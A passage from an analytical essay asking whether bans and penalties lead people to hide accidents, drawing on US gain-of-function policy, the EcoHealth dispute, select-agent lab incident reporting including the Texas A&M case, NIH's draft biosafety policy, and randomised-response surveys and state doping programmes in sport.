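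If the virologist says nothing and a technician is infected with the altered virus a month later, reporting the accident would also reveal that the laboratory had missed the 24-hour deadline. The laboratory could then lose five years of funding. Reporting is now more beneficial, because the technician's doctors need to know what they are treating, but the virologist might still say that the technician was infected with the original virus. A funding rule could therefore lead to the concealment that critics of bans predict, even though the government had approved the project at the start.

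### Arguments over the new policy

Supporters think the danger justifies stopping the work. When Trump signed the 2025 order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said such research "might leak out by accident even and cause a pandemic". Critics of the earlier systems had complained that NIH helped decide which of its own projects needed stricter review. Bhattacharya wrote in the Wall Street Journal that under the new policy, agencies could no longer judge their own projects.

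Biosafety Now's *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research* argues that banning these experiments will not cripple the study of infectious disease, because they are only a "really tiny part" of it, a phrase taken from the virologist Imperiale. The field's small size also strengthens the case for a funding ban. If only a handful of American laboratories do the riskiest work, and most depend on NIH, ending that funding could stop nearly all of it. A lower reporting rate would then do little harm, because there would be few accidents to report.

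Many scientists expect the policy to reach much further. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that she thought it was intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. She also pointed out that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict the results, according to a Chinese translation of the article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). NIH's suspension of tuberculosis projects in 2025 supports her concern, although the agency acted under the earlier order.

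The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the line between dangerous research and "potential" dangerous research is ambiguous. ASM (2026) also complained that "the definitions are broad, the penalty for violation is high". The ambiguity matters to a scientist with a surprising result because work that has become only potentially dangerous requires a halt, a risk assessment and a report to the agency, but the 24-hour deadline applies only to work that may be prohibited outright. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

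Some people who wanted tighter rules are also uneasy. Lipsitch had cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, but he told Reardon that the ways officials could apply the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Instead of hiding results, cautious scientists may respond to a vague rule by reporting anything that could conceivably qualify, which would leave officials with many harmless cases to review. Others may avoid the subject altogether. Either reaction would change the number of reports, but officials would learn little from that change about how safe the laboratories were.

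### EcoHealth Alliance and the late report

The best-known reporting dispute in this field involves EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. In 2014 it received an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses, and it paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology to do part of the work. Researchers there made viruses that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 review system covered this research. Some critics thought both should have covered it, while others agreed with NIH because the original virus could already infect human cells.

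As a condition of the grant, NIH required EcoHealth to stop experiments with any combined virus that grew more than ten times as well as the original, and to inform NIH at once. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of these viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. NIH described the result as unexpected. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in April 2018 and that NIH had not objected at the time.

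EcoHealth's next annual report, which covered work in Wuhan, was due in September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until August 2021. EcoHealth said it had tried to submit the report in 2019 but had been locked out of NIH's online system. NIH examined the system and said it had found no evidence of a lockout.

At a congressional hearing in May 2024, members of both parties questioned EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak. Democrats stressed that investigators had found no evidence that EcoHealth's research started the pandemic, but also criticised the organisation for failing to meet reporting requirements. HHS suspended EcoHealth's grants two weeks later, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years.

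The government's account, if correct, shows that a grant recipient can fail to report even when its work is legal and its funder knows about it. EcoHealth would have had a motive to delay reporting the mouse result, because NIH might have stopped the experiments. But EcoHealth describes a disagreement about one report and a technical problem with the other. The pause is an unlikely cause on either account, because NIH had decided that it did not cover the grant and had lifted it before either report was due. Neither report is known to have described an accident. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or from infected animals, but neither answer would show that the pause led anyone to hide anything.

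EcoHealth and NIH disagreed about whether EcoHealth had met its duty to report, even though the grant set the reporting threshold at a tenfold increase in growth. Under the 2026 policy, scientists have to judge whether a result might have "significant negative societal consequences", which leaves much more room for honest disagreement and for excuses.

### Did the pause move work abroad or hide accidents?

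The Congressional Research Service warns that restrictions could encourage scientists to move to countries with looser rules, or to private institutions outside federal oversight. The prediction is reasonable, but there is little evidence that this happened after 2014. NIH awarded the grant for the Wuhan research several months before the pause began, so that research is not an example. The anonymous scientist who spoke to Undark wondered who would do the work if American-funded teams did not, and under what rules, but did not name anyone who had moved.

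Nobody seems to have compared American and foreign publications before and after the pause, as economists did for stem cells. The pause affected only 21 projects, 10 of which were later exempted, so even a careful comparison might not detect a change. The 2026 policy makes one kind of relocation harder by prohibiting federal money for life-science research in countries of concern, but it can't stop those countries from paying for the research.

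There is better evidence that tighter scrutiny led some scientists to give up work. Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher now at Emory University, cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her own lab in 2015. Two years later, biosafety officers at the University of Pittsburgh brought police to confiscate a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses, which they believed were subject to special security rules. The FBI then called her, and she hired a lawyer. Lakdawala said the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous. The university said it had followed the correct procedures. She told Undark that she now avoids putting herself in that position. Her experience concerned security rules rather than the pause, but a scientist who has seen a colleague treated this way may be slower to tell a biosafety officer about a doubtful result.

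No one is known to have hidden an accident because of the pause, and the reporting model gives little reason to expect that anyone would. NIH had written to the institutions whose projects it thought were affected, so reporting an accident would not have revealed that the work existed. A scientist who continued with private money broke no federal rule, and one who stopped could hope for an exemption or wait for the pause to end. Only someone who secretly continued with federal money would have had much more to hide than before.

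Still, the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none occurred. The Congressional Research Service found that no single body collects all reports of laboratory incidents in the United States, and that some reports never leave the institution where the incident happened. Which incidents a laboratory must report depends partly on the pathogen and on who pays for the work. If a project moved to a private company after 2014, its accidents may therefore be missing from federal records.

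## Accident reporting in licensed pathogen laboratories

Unlike the federal limits on gain-of-function research, which depend on who funds the work, the American licensing system for select agents applies regardless of funding. Select agents are a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. Research on them is legal, and the government knows which laboratories do it. If laboratories hide accidents even then, a ban can't be the only reason people hide them in forbidden work.

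### How the Select Agent Program works

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service run the Federal Select Agent Program. GAO, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, described the registration process in October 2007. A laboratory must list the agents it wants to use, explain its experiments, submit a floor plan and appoint an official to answer for the work. The FBI vets everyone who will have access to the agents. Lying on the forms can bring up to five years in prison.

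In 2007 the Federal Select Agent Program aimed to inspect each site once in a three-year registration period, although nothing required it to. Inspections are now more frequent. In 2024 the programme carried out 196 inspections, and 230 organisations were registered.

Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release of a select agent immediately after discovering it and submit a complete report within seven calendar days, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3*. A release occurs when an agent exposes a worker or escapes its primary barriers, such as a safety cabinet. A jab from a needle used with a select agent counts as an exposure, so it must be reported even if the worker stays healthy.

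Breaking the rules can cost an individual up to $250,000 and an organisation up to $500,000 per violation. The agencies can also suspend or revoke a registration, or refer a case for prosecution. GAO's *Biological Laboratories* (2010) pointed out that laboratories which reported their own violations had no immunity from these penalties. It suggested a lower fine for those who filed a proper report, much like the discount in Kaplow and Shavell's model. The health department replied that it had no legal authority to offer immunity. GAO disagreed, because the law sets only maximum fines, so officials can charge less.

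### More reports, few infections

In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, none of which led to illness, death or spread outside a laboratory. It also received nine reports of losses and none of thefts. Eight of the losses turned out to be record-keeping errors, and in the ninth case the laboratory found the missing material.

The table compares 2024 with three earlier years. The 2015 figure comes from SEJ's *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents*, and the 2018 figure from an official report to Congress that the campaign group Judicial Watch published.

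| Year | Reported releases or possible exposures | Workers who became ill |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 199 | 0 |
| 2018 | 193 | 0 |
| 2023 | 215 | 1 |
| 2024 | 273 | 0 |

Reports rose by 27% between 2023 and 2024, but the number of accidents may not have risen. When reports increased in the programme's early years, the CDC attributed the rise to laboratories knowing and following the rules better. Similarly, GAO found that the American nuclear power industry's safety institute treats a fall in a plant's reports as a possible sign that managers have stopped supporting reporting.

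Only one of the 488 reports from 2023 and 2024 involved a worker who became sick. If laboratories reported only the accidents they couldn't hide, a large share of the reports would involve sick workers. Laboratories are evidently reporting many minor exposures, though they could still be leaving out many others.

The totals also depend on who reports and what is on the list. In 2018, 127 of the 193 reports came from unregistered organisations. These can include hospital laboratories, which may unexpectedly find a select agent in a patient's sample, so the totals are a weaker guide to licensed research than they appear. Regulators have since taken Brucella, a group of bacteria that infect livestock and people, off the list, and this change alone may lower future totals. North Carolina's health department told laboratories that it would end the need for select agent forms, although Brucella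 still causes the most commonly reported laboratory infections.

### Texas A&M University

The programme's best-known failure also involved Brucella. On 9 February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M caught Brucella while cleaning an aerosol chamber, a device that researchers there used to make animals breathe in bacteria. She was an experienced tuberculosis researcher, but nobody had trained her to work with Brucella. Her safety glasses did not fit tightly, and an investigation concluded that the bacteria had entered through her eyes.

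According to GAO testimony, CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later, although another passage in the same testimony dates the inspection to April. Inspectors would have had nothing to find in February, because the worker did not fall ill until more than six weeks after the exposure. Her doctor first diagnosed flu. Tests confirmed brucellosis on 16 April, after she remembered the experiment and mentioned it to her doctor. The CDC said that if she had not told her doctor, the infection might have spread to her nervous system or the lining of her heart.

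The university should have reported the case at once, but did not. That same month, blood tests indicated that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever, as the Dallas Morning News (2007) later revealed. The university did not report those exposures either. In November 2006, GAO visited the campus for a study of high-containment laboratories and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the incidents were at the meeting, but none mentioned them.

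The Sunshine Project, a small Texas group that monitored biodefence research, brought the incidents to light. While investigating laboratories competing to host a new national facility, it requested Texas A&M's records under the state's freedom-of-information law. The university released e-mails about the infection on 10 April 2007, according to the group's statement on Scoop. The university told the CDC about the Brucella case that month, a year after the diagnosis. CDC inspectors visited from 16 to 18 April, according to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007).

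In late June the Sunshine Project published its findings about Q fever. On 30 June the CDC ordered Texas A&M to stop all its work on select agents. A CDC spokesman said in CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) that the agency had never given a laboratory such a broad order.

The CDC then sent 18 investigators. CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) lists what they found, including three missing vials, experiments the CDC had not approved, and at least seven cases in which unapproved people had access to select agents.

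In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, the largest fine yet for select agent violations. A government spokesman quoted in CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) counted more than a dozen violations, so the maximum fine would have been over $6 million. The suspension probably cost more than the fine. The university's president said the laboratory accounted for 1% of an annual research budget of $570 million. At that rate, eight months of closure had interrupted nearly $4 million of work. Edward Hammond, who had directed the Sunshine Project, thought the publicity did the most damage.

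The university said it had believed it had to report only confirmed illnesses. That could explain why it did not report the Q fever exposures, since none of the three workers became ill. It does not explain the Brucella case, which was a confirmed illness, or what happened in November 2006, when GAO asked about exposures in general. The university's biosafety officer later gave GAO a report on the Brucella case that was dated June 2006 but discussed events from 2007. The university did not explain the discrepancy.

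Although the laboratory had a licence, it was in much the same position as one doing banned research, because an honest report would have revealed violations. The university admitted in August 2007 that the infected worker was not authorised to work with Brucella and that the laboratory was not cleared for the experiment. Nobody has shown that this was why the infection went unreported, and the university had other reasons to keep it quiet. It was competing for the national facility, and news of an infection would probably have hurt its bid.

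### When is a worker "exposed"?

Some of the disagreement at Texas A&M was about what the word means. Only about half of people infected with the Q fever bacterium show symptoms, so laboratories test their workers' blood for antibodies. A high level suggests exposure but doesn't show when or where it happened. One of the Texas A&M workers had recently come from a clinical laboratory in China where the bacterium was present. Another claimed to have been exposed many years earlier.

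After the CDC discovered the test results, the university began reporting every raised antibody level. It later stopped, and told the CDC that an exposure should count only once symptoms appeared. CDC officials thought that these workers had caught the bacterium at the university and that waiting for symptoms was dangerous, but they agreed that the rules needed a clearer definition.

A similar argument arose over the University of Wisconsin-Madison, where the virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory makes altered forms of H5N1 bird flu. In 2013 a researcher there pricked a finger with a needle while working with an engineered strain. NIH learned of the accident and objected that the university had let the researcher quarantine at home. In December 2019 an air hose came loose from a trainee's protective hood during work with infected ferrets. The university decided that the trainee had not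 been exposed, and NIH heard about the incident only two months later.

Under NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022), high-containment laboratories must immediately report any accident that results in "an overt or potential exposure". Critics thought a loose hose obviously met that test, while the university relied on its own assessment of the risk. A policy of the University of Wisconsin-Madison (2020) sets out criteria and deadlines for notifying NIH, but someone still has to decide whether an incident meets them, and that person usually works for the institution that a report would harm.

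### The CDC's own anthrax accident

The CDC disclosed its anthrax accident of June 2014 the same month. Staff in one of its Atlanta laboratories had sent colleagues samples of anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed they had killed, and the recipients handled them without the protection that live anthrax requires. Nobody fell ill. Safety and Health Magazine's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that on 11 July the CDC stopped shipping high-hazard biological materials while an advisory committee reviewed its procedures. *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015* (Muoio, 2016) quotes Tom Frieden, the CDC's director, telling reporters that "the culture of laboratory safety needs to improve".

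In the reporting model, *b* and *p* were both unusually high for the CDC. Dozens of people needed medical advice, and with so many involved the news would probably have come out anyway. The CDC also helps run the programme that punishes laboratories for failing to report, so it would have looked especially bad if caught hiding an accident. At Texas A&M, by contrast, one worker was ill with a disease that rarely passes between people.

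However, disclosure harmed other people, because the accident contributed to the 2014 pause in gain-of-function funding. A researcher who remembers that may worry that an honest report could harm a whole field.

The CDC's mistake was also more common than official records showed. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, the Select Agent Program counted 10 incidents from 2003 to 2015 in which laboratories failed to kill a pathogen completely, and GAO found 11 more. The reporting form had no question about this kind of failure, so the programme could not easily pick out the cases. Accidents can go uncounted even when no one hides them.

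### What is known about underreporting

Nobody has measured the share of laboratory accidents that go unreported. Most of the evidence comes from infections, because they can be traced through patients. After two American microbiologists died in 2000 from *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, investigators looked for other laboratory infections with it. They found 14 previously unreported cases, eight of them fatal. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) thought that the two microbiologists' deaths might have been prevented if the earlier cases had been known. If laboratories can fail to report deaths, they probably miss or ignore many needle-sticks. But the finding concerns a single bacterium that is not a select agent, so it may not apply to licensed laboratories with a strict duty to report.

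Other studies show that laboratory workers fail to notice many accidents. In early reviews of laboratory infections, as many as 80% of the reported cases could not be traced to a particular incident, and a more recent study found much the same. GAO noted that a nuclear plant can detect a lapse with a radiation detector, whereas in a biology laboratory the only objective proof of most accidents is that someone becomes ill. Many accidents are therefore missing from the records because nobody knew they had happened, and changing the penalties would not get them reported.

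The Sunshine Project read the minutes of biosafety committees, the groups that oversee risky research at each institution, and found nine more accidents in US high-containment laboratories, including four that exposed workers. This method can find accidents that the public didn't know about, but not ones that nobody reported to the committee.

GAO's 2010 report is the fullest account of why laboratory staff don't report accidents. Its investigators interviewed biosafety specialists, laboratory directors and officials, and compared laboratories with airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals. The specialists said workers feared punishment, damage to their own or their institution's reputation, and the loss of research money. Some did not realise an incident was reportable. Others saw no benefit in reporting, or did not want to take time away from their work. Many researchers work alone, sometimes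 overnight, so an accident may have no witness. Specialists also believe most accidents are the worker's own fault, which gives the worker little reason to report them.

These are specialists' opinions, not a survey of laboratory workers, and they don't show which reasons matter most. Nearly all of the reasons would apply whether or not the research was legal. A ban would make the fear of punishment much worse, but embarrassment, lost time and the lack of witnesses would still be reasons not to report an accident without one.

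Biosafety staff at one university told GAO that researchers there had at first feared their reports would be used against them. The staff said this changed once people saw that reports led to safer laboratories rather than punishment.

### Canada's national system

Since December 2015, a single Canadian law has required both public and private organisations with a licence to handle human pathogens to report exposures to the Public Health Agency of Canada. The agency publishes yearly summaries that count the incidents and the people exposed, and describe the causes, such as a failure to follow standard procedures. Because it issues the licences, it can also compare the number of reports with the number of licensed laboratories. This comparison doesn't show what share of accidents are reported, but it can help identify places that report suspiciously little.

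The United States has no equivalent. The Select Agent Program covers only the agents on its list, while NIH's rules depend on funding and, for now, on whether the work involves recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In 2007 GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they were responsible for tracking all the country's laboratories at the two highest of the four biosafety levels. None of them was responsible, and none knew how many such laboratories existed. GAO counted 1,356 laboratories at the second-highest level that were registered to use select agents, but had no total for the rest.

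### NIH's draft biosafety policy

In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy covering biological hazards more generally, including natural pathogens as well as modified organisms. Any institution that receives NIH money would have to follow the policy in all its relevant laboratory research, including work that NIH doesn't fund. Unlike the July 2026 funding ban, the policy would set conditions on research without prohibiting any category of experiments.

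A comparison published by NIH (2026) sets out the changes to incident reporting. Institutions must now report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. Under the draft they would report:

- confirmed or possible laboratory infections
- escapes that could put the community at risk
- any incident at the two highest biosafety levels
- incidents at the second-lowest level that require treatment for a specific agent, beyond first aid
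- violations of the policy at any level

The third item would settle the dispute over the loose hose in Wisconsin, because staff would no longer have to judge whether an exposure had occurred. Institutions would handle minor incidents at lower biosafety levels internally. ABSA (2026), the association of biosafety professionals, had asked NIH in March to base its reporting criteria on risk.

The draft would also require institutions to post every report on their websites, including reports of minor incidents that don't go to NIH. At present, someone who wants to read a report can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Posting the reports would make investigations like the Sunshine Project's easier, at least for accidents that staff had written down.

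Publicity could discourage people from recording accidents. The draft form from NIH (2026) names the lead scientist and the pathogen, and identifies everyone else by job title. It also includes the root cause and a plan to correct it. Biosafety specialists told GAO in 2010 that colleagues in a small field can often work out who had an accident if they know only the pathogen and the experiment. GAO warned that even the impression of a breach of confidentiality can stop people from reporting. But if universities each post reports of dozens of minor spills, a single report may attract less attention, and a university that posts nothing may start to look suspicious.

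Enforcement would rely on a written assurance of compliance, signed by an official of the institution, approved by NIH and valid for four years. Compliance would be a condition of NIH funding, which would give institutions with NIH grants a strong reason to obey, but the policy couldn't bind a company that takes no NIH money. NIH asked the public how to encourage such organisations to comply voluntarily. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* adds that the draft proposes a centre to analyse incident data.

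The new form has a box for research that the biosafety committee never approved. A laboratory that ticks it admits to a violation, as Texas A&M would have done if it had reported promptly in 2006. Unless NIH treats laboratories that tick the box more leniently than those it catches, laboratories will be least likely to report accidents in unapproved work.

### What a licence adds, and whom it misses

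A licensed laboratory that follows the rules seems to risk little by reporting an ordinary accident. The Select Agent Program received 273 release reports in 2024, but it did not suspend or revoke any organisation's registration that year. It referred one organisation to federal investigators, and two were working under corrective action plans. Someone reporting an accident in banned research could expect much worse. The low penalty is probably as important as the inspections, since a routine visit may uncover little. At Texas A&M, the CDC found most of the problems only after the Sunshine Project had obtained the records and the university had reported the infection.

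The regulators are not fully independent, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the programme and also operate laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The Scientist reported that a later GAO investigation criticised the lack of independent oversight.

Since 2003 officials have learned of at least 100 cases in which select agents turned up at facilities that were not registered to have them, according to WorkTraining. Reporting a forgotten vial means admitting to illegal possession, so whoever finds one may be tempted to destroy it quietly.

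Artificial intelligence may increase the number of people who work outside the system. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that AI is helping more people attempt advanced biology. Some will be hobbyists or staff of poorly funded laboratories who mean no harm but lack safety training. GovAI proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses in biological work that uses AI. The registry would build on existing systems such as the Select Agent Program but accept reports from more people. GovAI also wants users to provide proof of biosafety training or similar assurances before they get access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities.

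The access requirement could help the registry by identifying some of these people before they have an accident, though those who use a freely downloadable model might never ask for permission. A hobbyist who reported a near miss might also lose access to the restricted model, so the registry would probably need to promise some protection to people who report.

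## Doping in sport

Nobody has measured what share of laboratory accidents goes unreported, but researchers have tried to measure hidden doping. Athletes who take banned drugs are experimenting on themselves, often without a doctor, and some of them are harmed. If they tell anyone about the harm, they may reveal the doping.

The surveys estimate how many athletes dope, which corresponds to the number of secret projects in the first section's model, but not how many were hurt by doping and hid it. The evidence about this hidden harm comes from steroid users' own accounts, a few medical emergencies and the files of the former East Germany.

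### The World Anti-Doping Code

Most international sports follow the World Anti-Doping Code, which the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) oversees. Under the version in force since 2021, athletes are strictly liable for what is in their bodies, so an athlete whose sample contains a banned substance has broken the rules even if a coach slipped the drug into a drink. Intent and fault affect only the penalty. A first violation usually brings a four-year ban if it was intentional and a two-year ban if it was not, though athletes who prove they were barely at fault may get much less.

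Strict liability gives honest athletes a reason to keep quiet too. An athlete who falls ill after taking a contaminated supplement can't report the product without risking a doping case, and would then have to prove where the drug came from.

Under the World Anti-Doping Code, athletes can get their bans reduced by confessing or by helping to expose others. Those who face a ban of at least four years get one year off if they promptly admit the violation after being charged. This may avoid a hearing, but it doesn't reveal a case the authorities had missed. If athletes confess before there is any other evidence, the authorities can cut the ban by up to half. They can suspend up to three-quarters of the ban for athletes who help expose other people's violations, or more if WADA agrees that the case is exceptional. None of these reductions depends on whether the athlete was ill and needed help,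 whereas some laws protect drug users who call an ambulance.

In the first section's model, an athlete who would get two years for confessing and four for being caught should confess only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. Informing on others could lower that threshold to 25%. Both figures are optimistic, because they are based on the largest discount and leave out the medals, income and reputation that an athlete would also lose by confessing.

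### Asking athletes without exposing them

Official tests can't show how common doping is. Only 1–2% of athletes' samples test positive each year, and nobody knows how many users the tests miss. *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* (2026) points out that athletes may also deny doping when a researcher asks them directly, for fear of exposure.

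A randomised-response survey gets around this by letting chance decide which question a person answers. In the version researchers tried at two championships in 2011, each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether that person was born in the first half of the year. If it fell later, the athlete said whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules in the past 12 months by using a prohibited substance or method. The researchers didn't know whose birthday the athlete had in mind, so they could not tell which question a yes or no answered.

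Let *q* be the chance of getting the doping question, *d* the share of athletes who doped, and *y* the share who answer yes to either question. About half of all people are born in the first half of the year, so

*y* = *q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × 0.5

The researchers know *q* and can count *y*, which gives them

*d* = (*y* − (1 − *q*) × 0.5) ÷ *q*

Suppose 900 athletes take part and *q* is two-thirds. About 600 get the doping question and 300 get the birthday question, to which about 150 answer yes. If there are 270 yes answers in all, the other 120 must come from athletes who doped, and 120 out of 600 is 20%. The privacy makes the estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 if all 900 had truthfully answered a direct question.

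### The 2011 championships

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports athletes' answers to surveys at two competitions. At the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, 1,203 of the 1,290 athletes approached took part. At the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar, 965 of 1,030 did.

About 46% of the athletes in Daegu answered yes, compared with the about 16% expected if nobody had doped. The formula gives estimated past-year doping rates of 43.6% in Daegu (95% confidence interval 39.4–47.9%) and 57.1% in Doha (52.4–61.8%). Drug tests at the same events found 2 positives among 440 athletes in Daegu (0.5%) and 24 among 670 in Doha (3.6%).

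Some athletes answered so fast that they may not have read the questions. All athletes had to press "yes" twice to start the survey, and some may have kept pressing it. When Ulrich and colleagues removed at least the fastest 30% of answers, the estimates fell to 30–31% in Daegu and 45–49% in Doha, which the researchers treated as lower limits. Lying would probably lower the estimates, since athletes who doped have more reason to say no than clean athletes have to say yes. If a fifth of the dopers in Daegu had falsely denied doping, the true figure would be about 55%.

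WADA paid for the survey, but the results took nearly six years to appear while WADA, the international athletics federation and the researchers negotiated over who had the authority to publish them. A sport's governing body can also be harmed when people learn how common a banned practice is.

Andrea Petróczi, who had helped run the survey, led the main challenge to its figures. The researchers had also tried a second method at both events, with the same athletes in Daegu and a separate group in Doha. Each athlete saw five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, analysed these counts and got much lower estimates. They concluded that many athletes don't follow the instructions in such surveys, and warned against assuming that the higher figure is closer to the truth.

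In *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) replied that athletes who had to keep a running total in their heads may have lost count. When the researchers allowed for this, the same counts gave much higher estimates of doping.

| Method | Daegu | Doha |
|---|---|---|
| Random question, all answers | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Random question, at least the fastest 30% removed | 30–31% | 45–49% |
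| Counting statements, Petróczi and colleagues | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting statements, allowing for lost count | 36.7% | 39.9% |
| Positive drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |

The 2022 analysis fits the counts better in Daegu and the 2023 analysis fits them better in Doha, so the counts can't settle the argument. A control question about vitamins and other legal supplements is more helpful. The random-question method found that about 70% of athletes in Doha used them, in line with other studies of elite athletes. Petróczi and colleagues' analysis put the figure at 8.6%, which is hard to believe. But a method that is right about supplements could still be wrong about doping. In another study they describe, the two methods roughly agreed about one kind of supplement (59% and 63%) but not about doping (55% and 13%).

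The 2011 figures may also be a poor guide to other years and events. The Conversation's *Enhanced Games* (2026), by an expert group of the French health research institute Inserm, notes that the survey took place when Russia was running a state doping programme and a corrupt president led the athletics federation. Most other surveys of this type estimated that between 0 and 25% of elite athletes doped, according to Petróczi and colleagues, though many covered national or regional competitors. A newer study, *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (2024), put the past-year figure at 6.5–9.2%. It asked athletes directly, so some probably hid their doping.

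These estimates give a rough chance that testing catches an athlete who dopes. If 43.6% of the 440 athletes who gave samples in Daegu had doped, that would be about 192 people, and the tests caught two of them, or 1%. With Petróczi and colleagues' estimate, the tests caught 2%. For Doha, the two estimates give 6% and 34%. A test detects only fairly recent use, but elite athletes face many tests, so their chance of being caught at some point in their career is higher. But an athlete in Daegu who expected to face only that test had little reason to confess in return for half the penalty.

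### Harm that users hide from doctors

Athletes seem more willing to admit using illegal drugs than to admit doping. Petróczi and colleagues describe a German study in which researchers questioned some young elite athletes directly and used the random-question method with others. Only 0.2% admitted doping when asked directly, compared with 6.8% under the random-question method. For illegal drugs, the figure was 7% with both methods. The sporting ban explains this difference better than fear of the law, which should have led athletes to hide their illegal drug use as well. However, athletes may also find cheating their rivals more shameful than using illegal drugs.

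People who never compete hide their steroid use too, even though no sporting ban applies to them. In *Anabolic steroid users' attitudes towards physicians* (2004), Harrison Pope and three colleagues interviewed weightlifters from American gyms. Of the 43 who used steroids, 56% had never told any doctor. Many thought doctors knew little about the drugs, and 40% trusted information from their dealers at least as much as information from doctors. Few are likely to have faced drug tests, so sporting rules can't explain most of this silence. Fear of the law may have kept some of them quiet, since possessing steroids without a prescription is a crime in the United States.

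A user who hides steroid use from a doctor may miss treatment for heart or liver damage, or be treated for the wrong cause. Nobody knows how often this happens. Researchers could use a random-question survey to ask athletes whether they had hidden an injury caused by doping, but the 2011 survey covered only doping itself.

In February 2011 the Italian cyclist Riccardo Riccò entered hospital gravely ill with kidney failure. He had already served a ban for doping at the 2008 Tour de France. A doctor told the authorities that Riccò had admitted giving himself a transfusion of his own blood, which he had kept in a refrigerator for 25 days. Riccò later denied saying this. His team dismissed him, and in 2012 an Italian sports tribunal banned him for 12 years.

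If the doctor's account is right, Riccò told the truth when he thought he might die. In the model, the value of the help that a report brings, *b*, then exceeded any penalty. An athlete with a milder complication would have less to gain from honesty, and anyone who followed the case learned that a doctor might pass on what a patient said. But Italy had made doping a crime in 2000, so we can't use the case to separate the effect of fearing a sporting ban from the effect of fearing the police.

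### State doping in East Germany and Russia

Many East German athletes did not know that they were doping. After the country ceased to exist in 1990, the biologist Werner Franke and the former discus thrower Brigitte Berendonk obtained secret reports and theses by doctors and scientists in the state doping programme, which they described in *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (1997). The state had given male hormones to several thousand athletes a year. It included girls because the drugs improved women's performances most. Coaches often told young athletes that the pills were vitamins.

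The doctors recorded the damage, some of which needed surgery or other treatment. So the people running the programme knew about the harm, but they hid it from the patients and their parents. In 2000 a Berlin court convicted the country's former sports chief, Manfred Ewald, and its leading sports doctor, Manfred Höppner, of being accessories to bodily harm. Both received suspended sentences.

The ban on doping gave East German officials a reason to deceive foreign testers. It is a weaker explanation for why they lied to their own athletes, since they could have told the adults the truth and sworn them to secrecy. They may also have lied because parents might have refused, and because athletes who didn't know about the doping couldn't reveal it if they defected. The athletes had little chance to report anything, because they did not know what had made them ill and the state controlled their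 doctors, their careers and the press.

In Russia, more of the athletes knew about the doping. In 2016 the Canadian lawyer Richard McLaren, investigating for WADA, found that officials had hidden positive tests and that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in the scheme or benefited from it. The Moscow laboratory responsible for detecting doping was helping to conceal it. The marathon runner Liliya Shobukhova said she had paid about €450,000 to cover up her own violations. In 2020 a French court convicted Lamine Diack, the former president of the international athletics federation, of corruption over the concealment of Russian cases. An athlete who reported the scheme to the federation might therefore have been telling someone who profited from it.

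The runner Yuliya Stepanova and her husband Vitaly, who had worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, told a German television channel about the doping system in 2014. They had to leave the country. Stepanova had already served a ban for doping, and in 2016 the International Olympic Committee cited that ban when it refused to let her compete at the Rio Olympics as a neutral athlete. Shobukhova, who also gave evidence, had seven months taken off her ban.

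The sporting ban explains more of the secrecy in Russia than in East Germany, because the Russian scheme existed to get athletes past the testers. But a ban alone doesn't give officials the power to end a career or drive a witness abroad. These athletes had to fear their own government as well as the sporting authorities, so their silence is weak evidence of how athletes elsewhere respond to the World Anti-Doping Code.

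### The case for supervised doping

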